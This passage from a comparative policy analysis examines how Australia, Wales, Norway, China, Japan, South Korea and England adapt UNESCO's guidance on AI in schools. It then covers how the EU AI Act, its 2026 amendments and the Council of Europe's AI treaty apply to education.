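A clause that governments keep because of a law may still have little effect. Estyn's *A new era* (2025), for example, concludes that too many schools that had begun to explore AI were unclear about their legal duties on personal data.

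### Do the cheap clauses survive?

The parts of UNESCO's guidance that governments drop most consistently are those on funding. Neither the Australian framework nor the Welsh advice attaches a sum to teacher training, and neither government funded anyone to carry out validation. The clauses that Australia adopted required almost no spending by the ministers who signed them. Much of the work of implementing them falls to school staff, and the time it takes appears in no ministry's budget.

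Cost does not explain how governments have treated the minimum age. Including one in a guideline is free, yet Australia omitted it and Wales left it to vendors. The expense of enforcement is a weak explanation too, since the same governments published many other clauses without any plan to enforce them. Cost also can't explain why Norway acted in 2026 and not in 2024, when a limit would have cost the same.

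A government that paid for an expensive clause while dropping free ones would also be evidence against this explanation. Lithuania may turn out to be an example. According to the OECD's annex, it is preparing a national register of approved AI tools, which will need staff and regular updates. Wales, which supplies tools through Hwb, is a weaker example because the platform already existed.

### Do clauses survive when teachers carry them?

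The third possibility is that ministries keep a clause if they can give the work to schools, and drop or soften it if the work would fall on themselves or on companies. The table seems to support this. Teachers and schools can act by themselves on data protection, human oversight and plural opinions, and four of the six cells for those demands show adoption, compared with one of the 12 cells for the other demands. Counting the minimum age in the first group, because a school can enforce an age limit, changes the figures to four out of eight and one out of ten.

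This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because of how the categories are defined. Dilution includes dropping the person responsible, so when a ministry passes its own duty down to a school, the cell is almost automatically classed as dilution. A better test is to see how one government edits its own text, which is possible with the consultation draft of the AI in Schools Taskforce's *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*.

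| Subject | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| What pupils type in | Tools used in ways that "protect inputs by or about students" | "students, teachers and staff take appropriate care" |
| Human control | "decisions remain in human control" | "teachers and school leaders retain control" |
| Explaining the tools | Humans "can understand the reasoning" behind outputs | Vendors ensure users "broadly understand the methods" |
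| Monitoring | "schools regularly monitor" the tools | Impact "is actively and regularly monitored" |
| Disputed decisions | People "able to challenge" them | "opportunities to question" them |

This explanation predicts the change to pupils' inputs. The draft called for tools and data-sharing methods that protect whatever pupils enter, but under the final version pupils and teachers have to be careful. The drafters also dropped an explanatory passage saying that developers "should be expected" to build their datasets ethically and be open about their practices. Furze (2023), in *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools*, objected that teachers and schools cannot guarantee safety and privacy. The objection is surely right about privacy, since a teacher cannot find out what a company does with a pupil's prompt.

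Other edits went the opposite way. The draft made schools responsible for monitoring, but the final version does not assign it to anyone in particular. The clause on explaining tools, which did not name vendors in the draft, now gives them a vague duty. Ministers also strengthened the privacy clause by limiting how long anyone may keep student data and banning its sale, rules that mostly bind companies. Overall, the edits look more like a negotiation between unions, school systems and officials than a steady transfer of work to teachers.

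Wales supports the explanation more consistently. Its teachers should check age ratings, watch for bias and be considerate of language, and its schools should assess each product and organise training. The material from Aragon does too. Teachers there should consider whether AI suits the lesson, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk to pupils' rights. These are good questions, but a ministry could answer them once for a whole country.

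Norway counts against the explanation because its government took a duty away from teachers. Norwegian primary teachers no longer have to judge from class to class whether pupils are mature enough for a chatbot, because the government has given a general answer. None of the three explanations would have predicted this. Norway had no law that fixed the age, the clause would always have cost little to adopt, and leaving the decision with teachers was the easy course. UNESCO's age clause had been available for almost three years when the government acted. By then, test scores had been falling for a decade and the government had already banned smartphones from schools. Steiner-Khamsi would probably have started with these domestic conditions.

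## How four countries give the same words different meanings

Norway's age rule is close to UNESCO's but addresses a different concern. Similarly, China, Japan, South Korea and England use the guidance's main terms with different meanings. All four governments promise that AI in schools will be safe and that people will stay in charge of it, and all four want people to understand the technology. But officials interpret these goals so differently that a use one ministry recommends can break another's safety standards.

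"Human-centred" is the loosest of these terms. UNESCO's 2023 guidance connects it with humanistic values such as human agency, inclusion and equity, according to a summary from ENETOSH, a European network for safety and health training. The foreword to the guidance warns that AI "must not usurp human intelligence". On this reading, the "human" is anyone the software affects, which in a school usually means the pupil, but a ministry can use the same phrase to mean someone else.

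### China

On 12 May 2025 a committee of China's education ministry released two guides for schools, one on teaching pupils about AI and one on using generative AI. The second, *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), begins by listing what it is based on: Xi Jinping Thought, decisions of the Communist Party, a plan to make China an "education powerhouse" by 2035, and an earlier ministry notice on AI education. It cites no international text, although the Chinese government jointly organised UNESCO's 2019 conference in Beijing.

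On two points, though, the Chinese rules are closer to UNESCO's than the Australian, Welsh or Norwegian ones are. Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, but their teachers may use it in class. Chinese children usually leave primary school at about 12, so this rule comes close to UNESCO's minimum age of 13 for using a chatbot without an adult. The ministry also tells local education departments to keep a "whitelist" of tools that schools may use. UNESCO wanted official validation of tools, and Australia and Wales both weakened that clause.

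The resemblance to UNESCO's guidance may be a coincidence. The end of primary school is a convenient cutoff, which Norway also chose, and a government that already controls what software may publish had little need for UNESCO to suggest a whitelist. The whitelist also has a second purpose, which is clear from what Chinese officials mean by "safe".

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers protection from both accidents and deliberate harm, so the guide's translators at Georgetown University had to write "safety" in some places and "security" in others. The ministry uses the word for data security, ethical review, supervision of content and control of risks. It also wants schools' use of AI to be "correct in direction, healthy in content, and positive in orientation". China's 2023 rules on generative AI services already require companies to uphold "core socialist values" in their software's output.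 A chatbot could therefore count as unsafe for leaking a child's address or for giving an unwelcome answer about a political event. UNESCO's validators were meant to check whether a tool helps anyone learn, but the Chinese guide contains no such test for whitelisted tools, so the clause looks more like reinterpretation than adoption.

The human at the centre of the Chinese rules is the teacher. AI may complement human-led teaching but not replace it (Zou, 2025, *Guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools*, China Daily). Teachers may not have AI answer pupils' questions directly and should avoid using its output directly to evaluate pupils. This is firmer than the Welsh advice on marking. The ministry's reasons are partly moral. It calls "cultivating moral people" the fundamental task of education, and presumably few officials would leave that task to AI.

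Elsewhere in the same guide, the ministry undercuts the rule. In regions short of teachers, AI "digital teachers" may answer pupils' questions and flag the complex ones for a person. AI may also generate and grade homework. A head teacher in a remote county could fairly conclude that human-led teaching is only for schools with enough teachers.

AI literacy is covered mainly in the companion guide, where it serves national strategy. The ministry's November 2024 notice, *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools*, set the goal of making AI education "basically universal" by 2030. The youngest pupils would simply experience AI in class, and high-school pupils would ideally complete creative projects with advanced tools. The Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI education in primary and secondary schools* links the notice to China's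 aim of nurturing innovative talent. According to China Policy's *AI education guidance in elementary and secondary schools*, the 2025 guides also aim to make AI literacy part of schools' written evaluations of each pupil's all-round qualities.

The guide on generative AI is more about everyday teaching, but it also mentions self-reliance in science and technology and the efficiency of the national innovation system. All this is much closer to UNESCO's 2019 Beijing text, which refers to a "massive pool" of local AI professionals, than to UNESCO's 2021 wording about the knowledge and judgement to question AI.

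The guide assigns duties to education departments, schools, teachers, pupils, parents and companies. Most of these duties are recommendations. Teachers face some of the firmest prohibitions, while companies should "avoid" illegal or unethical use. National law binds companies separately.

China is a thorough case of localization. Officials tied human control of AI to the teacher's moral authority. They left out any procedure for pupils to contest a decision, which would have made human control a claim that pupils could bring against the school. A Chinese ministry gains more by citing the Party than by citing UNESCO, so officials were not borrowing UNESCO's prestige. If anything, the ministry wants to influence other countries. GMT8 Press' news digest *The Ministry of Education releases two guidelines* (2025) lists contributing "Chinese solutions" to global education as one aim of the guides.

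### Japan

Japan's education ministry (MEXT) published an interim guideline on generative AI in July 2023, two months before UNESCO published its own guidance. According to The Japan Times (2023), the ministry said pupils should understand AI's drawbacks, including leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, before using it. The ministry called it inappropriate to hand in AI's work as one's own. It encouraged schools to use AI in English lessons and in group work, where AI could offer other points of view.

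In a notice to boards of education, MEXT (2024) described that first text as reference material to help schools judge whether to use chatbots. An expert panel began work on a revision in July 2024, and the ministry issued version 2.0 on 26 December. An October 2025 question-and-answer sheet for teachers from Tokushima's prefectural board of education lists the "human-centred principle" first among the main changes. Version 2.0 also has fuller advice on copyright, privacy, security and bias, and separate checklists for staff and pupils.

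MEXT's summary, *初等中等教育段階における生成AIの利活用に関するガイドライン* (2025), explains that human-centred use means treating AI's output as one reference among others, keeping its risks in mind, and having a human make the final judgement and take responsibility for it. Schools should also ask whether AI helps to develop the abilities set out in the national curriculum. The guidance therefore uses international-sounding vocabulary but has schools judge AI use by a domestic standard.

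In Japan, the human in "human-centred" AI is the person who makes the final decision. This version is less about rights than UNESCO's and stricter about blame. A teacher who copies a false AI-written comment into a pupil's report cannot hold the software responsible, even though the teacher did not choose how the model works and no checklist will let them inspect it.

The phrase "human-centric" also has a Japanese history. Japan's government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019, two months before both the Beijing Consensus and the OECD's principles. The provisional English translation of version 2.0 of MEXT's *Guideline for the Use of Generative AI in Elementary and Secondary Education* (2024) uses the same word. A researcher who attributes the guideline's wording to UNESCO could easily be wrong.

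In the Japanese curriculum, AI literacy mostly appears under an older name, "information-use ability", which covers handling information with any tool and includes good conduct online. The education ministry, MEXT, wants teachers of every subject to develop pupils' understanding of how generative AI works and their ability to learn with it. The ministry did not need a new subject or new specialist teachers for this, which is a good practical argument for adding AI literacy to an existing concept. The risk is that when teachers of every subject share the duty, none of them takes responsibility for it.

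The domestic aim is clearest in the advice for staff. MEXT expects AI to make school administration more efficient and so help with "work-style reform", the government's term for cutting excessive working hours. It also reasons that teachers who are used to the technology will teach better with it. Pilot schools have received money and attention, and MEXT's *これまでの生成AIに関する取組* (2026) lists 66 of them in the 2024 school year, 281 in 2025 and 562 in 2026. The later totals include "cooperating" and "certified" schools, so the real growth is probably somewhat slower, and even 562 is a small share of Japan's tens of thousands of schools.

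All the others work from the text. MEXT asked prefectural boards to pass the guideline to municipal boards, which were to pass it to schools. Some boards rewrote it before passing it on. The Gifu Prefectural Board of Education's leaflet *学校における生成AIの利活用について* (2025) tells teachers that the guideline neither bans AI across the board nor obliges anyone to use it. That is a fair reading, and it makes Japan a case of localization with a diluted duty. The rule that a human takes responsibility is clear, but no one above the school has to ensure that this person has the time or information to judge.

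### South Korea

South Korea's education ministry published ethics principles for AI in education in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. Their overall aim is AI that supports people's growth, and the ten principles under it include respect for teachers' expertise and learners' initiative, the safety of everyone involved, and transparent handling of data. Here the human at the centre is a person who is still developing, which is closer to UNESCO's meaning than the final judge in Japan's guidance or the teacher in China's.

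The ministry then pursued a much more concrete project, AI digital textbooks, in which software adapts exercises to each pupil's answers. Schools began using them in March 2025, starting with mathematics, English and computing in a few year groups. *Situated AI ethics* (Raffaghelli, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven countries handle the ethics of AI in schools. Its Korean entry describes a nationwide rollout with compulsory teacher training, as part of centralised long-term AI strategies. It also describes a strong expectation that everyone should be ready for AI, and a national story about being a global front-runner. In this setting, AI literacy means being ready to use what the country is about to adopt, whether or not a pupil can also question it.

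In August 2025 the National Assembly changed the law to classify the AI textbooks as supplementary educational material. Korean schools have to use official textbooks but can choose their supplementary material. Under pressure from critics, the ministry had already let schools decide whether to use the AI textbooks for the first year, and the vote put that choice into law. The dispute was over the word "textbook", which none of the international guidance defines.

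Raffaghelli and colleagues collected their documents between June and September 2025, before and after Korean legislators voted to demote a flagship product, but their summary table mentions only its rollout. The table also records broad acceptance of AI as progress in Korean society. The vote makes that seem doubtful, since legislators don't usually demote such a product where acceptance is so broad. None of the ten researchers lists a Korean institution, which may have contributed to this account, although the paper describes each of them as active in the country they covered.

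Dilution best describes the Korean case until the summer of 2025. The ministry had a principle of respecting teachers' expertise, then committed schools to AI textbooks and trained teachers to use them. Teachers could apply their expertise to how they used the textbooks, but had much less say in whether to use them. Since August 2025, schools have had more of the say that the principle implies, because of a change made by legislators. The parliamentary record would show whether anyone in the Assembly cited the ethics principles or UNESCO. If opponents of the textbooks did, Korea would also be a case of strategic use of outside authority, in this case against the ministry.

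### England

The Department for Education, which is responsible for schools in England only, first published a policy paper on generative AI in March 2023. By October, its *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023) drew on a government white paper about a "pro-innovation approach" to regulating AI. In January 2025 the department added a list of safety expectations for generative AI products, which is the most important document here. It revised the list on 19 January 2026, changing "expectations" to "standards" and adding sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

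The revised text, the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, refers to British law throughout, including data protection, online safety, equality and copyright statutes and the information regulator's code on children's data. It does not cite UNESCO or the OECD. The department did refer to international work in another document, *Generative AI call for evidence summary of responses*, where it promised to build on the agreements and discussions at the AI safety summit, which Britain itself hosted in 2023.

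The department treats safety as a property of the product and describes it in unusual detail. A tutoring chatbot should show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should avoid phrases such as "I think", and names or avatars that suggest a person, except in short exercises such as role-play in a language lesson. The session should end when a pupil reaches the time limit, and only a teacher or administrator should be able to reset it. The software should also look for signs of distress, such as a sudden rise in night-time use, and alert the member of staff responsible for child protection.

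The English and Chinese meanings of "safe" conflict over whether pupils should confide in AI. Chinese officials suggest that pupils, supervised by teachers and parents, could tell an AI assistant about anxiety over their studies and receive "emotional comfort". Under the English standards, a product should not invite emotional disclosures and should direct a distressed pupil to a person. Both governments agree that software should detect and report pupils in psychological trouble.

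England's Department for Education says AI products for schools should record how long each pupil uses them, how often the pupil asks the software to do the thinking, and how emotionally involved the pupil seems. It wants suppliers to keep only the data this requires and to restrict who sees it. UNESCO's member states agreed in 2021 on strict requirements for systems that monitor learners, whereas the department treats monitoring as part of what makes a product safe.

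The standards ask for "child-centred" design and do not use the UNESCO phrase. When ministers talk about humans, they mostly mean teachers. In *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, given on the day of the revision, Phillipson promised "a living, breathing human" at the front of every classroom and said that more than a thousand young people had been consulted and wanted the same. The consultation seems to have had some effect. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, written for the organisation Connected by Data, Tim Davies (2026) judged that many of the changes reflected what students had said. He also suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet the standards.

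England differs most from the other three countries in whom it holds responsible. The supplier that deals with the school is responsible for meeting the standards, even if another company further up the supply chain, such as the developer of the underlying model, has to make the fix. Teachers in Wales and Australia have no such protection. Enforcement is weak because the standards aren't binding beyond the laws they refer to. According to the trade site UKAuthority, companies agreed to the first version, which the department called the most detailed of its kind in the world. Google and Microsoft worked with the department on that version, so some of the companies expected to meet the standards also helped to set them.

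In November 2026 the department consulted on running its own certification scheme for educational software. Ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026). A week later the minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026), although the department's own standards list chatbots and personal tutors among the uses a developer can declare. MPs had already heard in September that school leaders were struggling to respond to the growth of AI (Tes, *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance*, 2026).

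AI literacy has a small place in all this. The department offers staff training on the risks to pupils' welfare, data and intellectual property, and on how to reduce them. In its policy paper, reproduced by ENETOSH, the department supports the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and hopes that AI will relieve teachers of administrative work. It is more cautious about pupils using AI, and says the evidence on this is still emerging. Phillipson told the summit that the public's "first demand" was safe AI in schools, and the government has to meet that demand before it can expand the use of AI in schools and get the benefits.

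England is therefore another case of localization. Officials fitted AI safety into the existing safeguarding system, with its named staff and statutory codes. They did not appeal to foreign authority and, like Chinese officials, preferred to offer their own. Phillipson invited the audience to help "shape the global consensus".

| | China | Japan | South Korea | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick officials use | Party and state plans | National curriculum | The ministry's own ethics principles | UK laws and codes |
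| "Human-centred" | Teachers lead | A person judges last and answers for it | AI supports people's growth | A teacher in every classroom, child-centred products |
| "Safe" | Secure data and acceptable content | Schools check for known risks | A general principle protecting everyone in education | Features that a product should have |
| "AI literacy" | Talent for national strategy | Part of information-use ability | Readiness for AI | Mostly staff knowing the risks |
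| Main bearer of the duty | Local education departments and teachers | Schools and teachers | The ministry, then schools | Suppliers |
| Domestic aim | Technological self-reliance | Shorter working hours for teachers | A lead in AI education | Public trust in wider use |
| Judgement | Localization | Localization with a diluted duty | Dilution until August 2025 | Localization |

None of the four countries is a clear case of a ministry citing UNESCO to win an argument at home. Ireland, which names UNESCO as a source, would be a better place to look for this. Large or confident education systems may need foreign authority less.

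### One language, several literacies

English-speaking governments disagree too, so differences between political systems can't explain all of this variation. *AI Education Policy*, a thematic comparison presented in 2026, reports preliminary results on school guidance from American states and the education authorities of the United Kingdom. American officials tend to write about innovation, readiness for work and cheating, and British officials about safeguarding, child protection and data. The American documents often present AI literacy as an adaptable technological skill, while the British ones present it as something closer to digital citizenship and responsible use.

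American states also differ in what they mean by AI literacy. Nearly all of them include it, but some mean technical proficiency and others ethical discernment, and a few put it inside existing computer science standards. A pupil who moves between states might be taught something different under the same name. Chinese provinces and Japanese prefectures also write their own versions, so the columns above may make each country's guidance look more uniform than it is. The American documents in the table date from 2023 and 2024, when officials were preoccupied with plagiarism, and England has rewritten its standards since.

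### Teachers as gatekeepers

Raffaghelli and colleagues examined the same material from the teacher's perspective. The ten researchers, who had 10 to 30 years' experience in educational technology, collected news reports, policy documents and studies on Australia, Finland, England, France, Italy, New Zealand and South Korea. They sorted these by five levels, from the individual teacher or pupil up to global pressures. Two of the researchers checked the entries for consistency, and each country's expert approved the final summary.

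Researchers found that officials and schools often cast teachers as "moral gatekeepers" of AI without giving them enough support. Finnish teachers have a lot of freedom but unclear rules. In Italy, the EU's AI Act makes schools responsible for the AI systems they use, which is more than many of them can manage. England leaves governance to individual schools or the trusts that run groups of them, with limited ethical guidance. New Zealand teachers, by contrast, can judge AI by the country's bicultural commitment to Māori, which shapes how schools use AI and interpret international frameworks.

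The finding also fits Japan, which the researchers did not study. Teachers there are told that a human must make the final judgment, which is a very pure form of gatekeeping. But the method can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the documents themselves and did not survey teachers. They also state that nobody has rigorously validated their model. The Korean case complicates the conclusion too. Teachers there received compulsory training, which is a kind of support, but it prepared them to use the product and presumably did little to help them refuse it.

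England's January 2026 standards came out just after the researchers had finished their country reports, and they move part of the judgement from teachers to suppliers. Until a certification scheme exists, schools still have to decide whether to believe suppliers who claim to meet the standards. Norway went further and took the decision away from primary teachers altogether. Some will be relieved, but those who had found a good use for AI with eleven-year-olds have lost it. The researchers want teachers to have more ethical agency, and they clearly prefer helping teachers make these decisions to leaving them fewer to make.

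### The case against UNESCO as the yardstick

Three of the four countries published their texts before UNESCO's guidance of September 2023, so those texts can't have diluted it or omitted parts of it. Korea's principles came out in 2022, England's policy paper in March 2023 and Japan's interim guideline in July 2023. China's guides date from May 2025, so this objection doesn't apply to them. Earlier UNESCO documents did exist when these countries wrote their texts, but Japan's human-centric principles are older than one of them, the Beijing Consensus.

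UNESCO's texts also reflect particular interests. Raffaghelli and colleagues argue that the organisation helps to legitimise the shared aims of governments and large technology companies by promoting cooperation and global standards. They argue that it also opposes those aims where they threaten human rights or cultural diversity. They cite Linderoth, Hultén and Stenliden, who found that the major international organisations persistently present AI in education in neoliberal terms, as a technical fix for social problems. Even the age limit of 13 matches the one that OpenAI, an American company, had already set in its terms of use.

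UNESCO's own definition of AI literacy changed between 2019 and 2021, which complicates its use as a fixed point for comparison. China's drive for AI talent counts as adoption under the 2019 Beijing definition but as reinterpretation under the 2021 one, so how researchers classify the same policy depends on which document they use.

Measuring national guidance against UNESCO's clauses also misses whatever UNESCO left out. For example, it would miss England's rule that a chatbot should make pupils attempt a problem first, which may matter more for learning than most of those clauses. Raffaghelli and colleagues go further and reject universal principles as the basis of ethics in schools. They argue that people work out what is ethical in a particular setting, and that compliance with a checklist tends to become "ethical washing".

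If each ministry's meaning is right for its own setting, no one can object when a government uses "safe" to cover political censorship. A definition's local origin does not help a pupil whose chatbot avoids a forbidden subject. Judging China, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom by the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI does not impose outside values on them, because all four approved it. Its requirements on monitoring pupils are therefore a fair test of both the Chinese and the English rules.

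No government voted on UNESCO's 2023 guidance, so it lacks that standing. It makes more sense to treat it as one proposal among several and compare what it and the national texts each oblige someone to do. UNESCO's guidance does well on teacher training, which it asked governments to fund. England's Department for Education gives developers far more detailed direction on products that do pupils' thinking for them.

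## When guidance becomes law

UNESCO cannot punish a ministry that ignores its guidance, but regulators can fine companies that break the EU's AI Act. Much of the Act also began as guidance. In 2019 an expert group wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for the European Commission, with seven non-binding requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and good data governance, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the wellbeing of society and the environment. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024.

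Legislators made particular organisations responsible for most of these requirements. The experts had asked for human oversight in fairly general terms. Under the Act, a company that sells certain systems must design them so that a person can understand the output, overrule it and stop the system, and the organisation using the system must assign someone to do this. But the Act leaves most of the requirement on the wellbeing of society and the environment to voluntary codes of conduct.

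The EU AI Act's list of risky uses in schools resembles the one in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. But UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation seven months after the European Commission published its proposal for the Act, so the Commission can't have copied the final text.

### What the Act covers in schools

A program that suggests lesson plans or drafts letters to parents escapes almost all of the Act. The strict rules cover AI systems intended for four purposes:

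- deciding who gets into a school, university or course, or which one they go to;
- evaluating what pupils have learned, including to decide what they study next;
- judging what level of education a person should receive;
- watching for cheating during tests.

The Commission proposed the first purpose and a narrower version of the second, and legislators added the rest. They classed all four as "high-risk" because these uses can shape a person's education and career. Companies may still sell high-risk systems and schools may still use them, but both must meet conditions.

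Most of the conditions apply to the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The company must look for risks and reduce them, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. It must also tell schools how accurate the system is and where it is likely to fail. Before selling the system, the company must assess whether the system meets these requirements and register it in an EU database. Afterwards, the company must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

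The school is the "deployer" and has a shorter list of duties. It must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system's performance, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell pupils that the system helps make decisions about them. State schools, and private schools that provide a public service, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

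A company can avoid most of these duties by concluding that its product doesn't pose a significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The company must document that conclusion and register the product, but it doesn't need prior approval. Systems that profile people, as an essay grader arguably does, don't qualify for the exemption. The Commission was still drafting guidelines on which systems count as high-risk in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), so companies selling borderline products have had little guidance.

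The Act bans companies from selling, and schools from using, AI that infers people's emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Parliament pushed for this ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal. It covers only systems that use biometric data such as faces or voices, so it prohibits a camera that flags bored pupils but not software that guesses a pupil's mood from the wording of an essay.

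Some researchers are unhappy with the ban on emotion recognition. In *The Coming but Uneven Storm*, a comparison of AI regulation published in the Journal of Learning Analytics, Kaliisa, Baker and colleagues (2025) point to early evidence that emotion recognition can benefit learners. The ban closes off work in their own field, learning technology.

The Act's AI literacy duty is much broader, because it applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever the risk. But it covers only staff and others who operate AI on the organisation's behalf. A school has this duty towards its teachers, but no article requires it to teach pupils about AI.

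### What applies now and what legislators postponed

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed simplifying the Act and linking the start of its high-risk duties to the readiness of supporting measures. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that legislators chose fixed dates instead. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

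| Rule | Start date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in education | 2 February 2025 | Applies, unchanged |
| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Applies, softened since 27 July 2026 |
| Chatbots must make clear that they are AI | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Applies, new |
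| High-risk duties for education systems | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 | Postponed by 16 months |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Not yet applicable |

Legislators justified the delay by saying that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. This argument is reasonable for companies, since it is hard to prove that a grader is accurate enough before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy. It is weaker for schools, because a head teacher can appoint someone to check the marks without a European standard.

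The old literacy clause required organisations to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level. A&O Shearman calls this an obligation of means, which is stricter than the purely voluntary model that legislators rejected. Still, a school whose teachers learn nothing from a training session has probably complied. The EU weakened its own law here, whereas dilution usually happens when a national text weakens an international one. The stated reason was the burden on smaller businesses, but the lighter duty also applies to schools.

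For some systems, the postponement may also last beyond 2027. If a company lawfully puts a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the company significantly changes the system's design. The company can also keep selling the same model to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities, probably including those for state schools, have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private school could in principle use an old grading system for longer, although few companies leave software unchanged for years.

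### An essay grader in a secondary school

Suppose a secondary school buys software that marks essays by fifteen-year-olds, and the marks count towards the end-of-year report. This is a high-risk use, because the software evaluates what pupils have learned. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI also covers this software.

| Question | What UNESCO asks for | What the Act requires from December 2027 |
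|---|---|---|
| Who checks the grader before schools use it? | An official body, on ethical and educational grounds | The company itself, which then registers the product |
| Who is responsible for the mark? | People | A trained person with authority to overrule the software |
| Who trains the teachers? | Governments, with funding | The school, with no funding attached |
| Who studies the long-term effects? | Governments | The company monitors how the product performs |
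| How old must a pupil be? | At least 13 to use a chatbot without an adult | No minimum age |

The Act handles human oversight better than UNESCO's guidance or any of the national texts from Australia, Wales or Japan. It separates what the company must build from what the school must do, and it requires the overseer to have real authority. But it sets no minimum time for the task, so a teacher who is competent, trained and authorised could still rush and approve every mark without checking it.

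The Act is weakest on validation. Education companies assess their own products, and of the high-risk uses the Act lists, only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. The required assessment covers accuracy, bias and safety, but not whether pupils write better after a year of software feedback, so a grading tool could pass even if it taught them to write for the software.

Many teachers will paste essays into a general chatbot instead of buying a grading tool. The Commission's non-binding guidelines for educators warn that such tools may lack appropriate safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*. There is also a legal risk, because an organisation that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can become its provider, with all the duties that companies have. A strict regulator could conclude that the school had done this,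 although a secondary school seems unlikely to write technical documentation for ChatGPT. The 2026 amendment also confirms that a company doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

The Act gives pupils a right to an explanation of the software's role in decisions that significantly affect them. This right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those start in December 2027, although legislators did not postpone the article itself. Until then, a pupil with an unfair mark has to rely mainly on the school's appeals procedure and on data protection law, which restricts important decisions made entirely by software.

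If a company breaks the high-risk rules, regulators will be able to fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller firms. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a state school that doesn't appoint an overseer may not be fined.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and would be the first binding international treaty on the subject. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the treaty needs five ratifications,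 at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so at least three members must still ratify the treaty before it binds anyone.

When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply its terms to companies through the AI Act. The treaty therefore adds little to the Act for a company selling an essay grader in the EU, and the Act's delay also postpones the treaty's effect on that company.

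The Council of Europe has also been working on rules specifically for education. In 2023 education ministers welcomed a proposal for a legal instrument that would apply the treaty to schools and universities. A workshop report from AIED 2025 (2025), an academic conference on AI in education, describes the planned instrument as a convention. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts* (2025) uses more cautious wording, requiring a "proposal for the development of a draft legal instrument" by 31 December 2026. In March 2026 the committee's parent body approved a new work plan with final outputs in November 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 9th plenary meeting* (2026).

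The committee has 15 funded members, who meet for four days a year on a budget of €57,000, and the equivalent of one full-time member of staff. It must also produce three other documents. The lead drafter is Mark Leiser, a specialist in digital regulation, and the drafters will consider automated assessment, profiling and over-reliance on AI, according to the Riga Graduate School of Law's *RGSL experts contribute to Council of Europe work on regulating AI*. The form of the instrument is undecided. If it becomes a treaty, governments will have to ratify it one by one, and the record of the Framework Convention isn't encouraging.

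The non-binding half of the work went faster. In September 2026 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on AI literacy. Its 22 guiding principles cover human rights and democracy as well as how AI works. The Council of Europe says this sets the recommendation apart from other frameworks, which it describes as mainly about technical skills. That seems unfair to UNESCO, whose student framework devotes two of its four groups of competencies to ethics and a human-centred mindset.

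### Do other countries copy the EU's list?

EU rules can spread because other legislatures copy them or because companies apply them everywhere. Kaliisa and colleagues expect the AI Act to become a standard in much of the world, mainly through companies. They cite the EU's data protection law, which changed how educational technology vendors and universities behave even in the United States.

The study's data can't show whether legislatures copy the EU AI Act. The study found 47 documents and kept 11, and two researchers coded each one against the OECD's five dimensions for describing AI systems, such as the data used and the people affected. The EU and China covered four dimensions each, and nobody covered all five. But many of the documents are strategies rather than laws, and nearly all those from outside the EU are older than the Act. The clear exception is the American executive order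 of January 2025, which removed rules.

Newer laws are a better test of whether legislators copied the EU. If they had, their laws would probably include the same four uses in education. Cheating detection would be the strongest evidence because it is the least obvious of the four.

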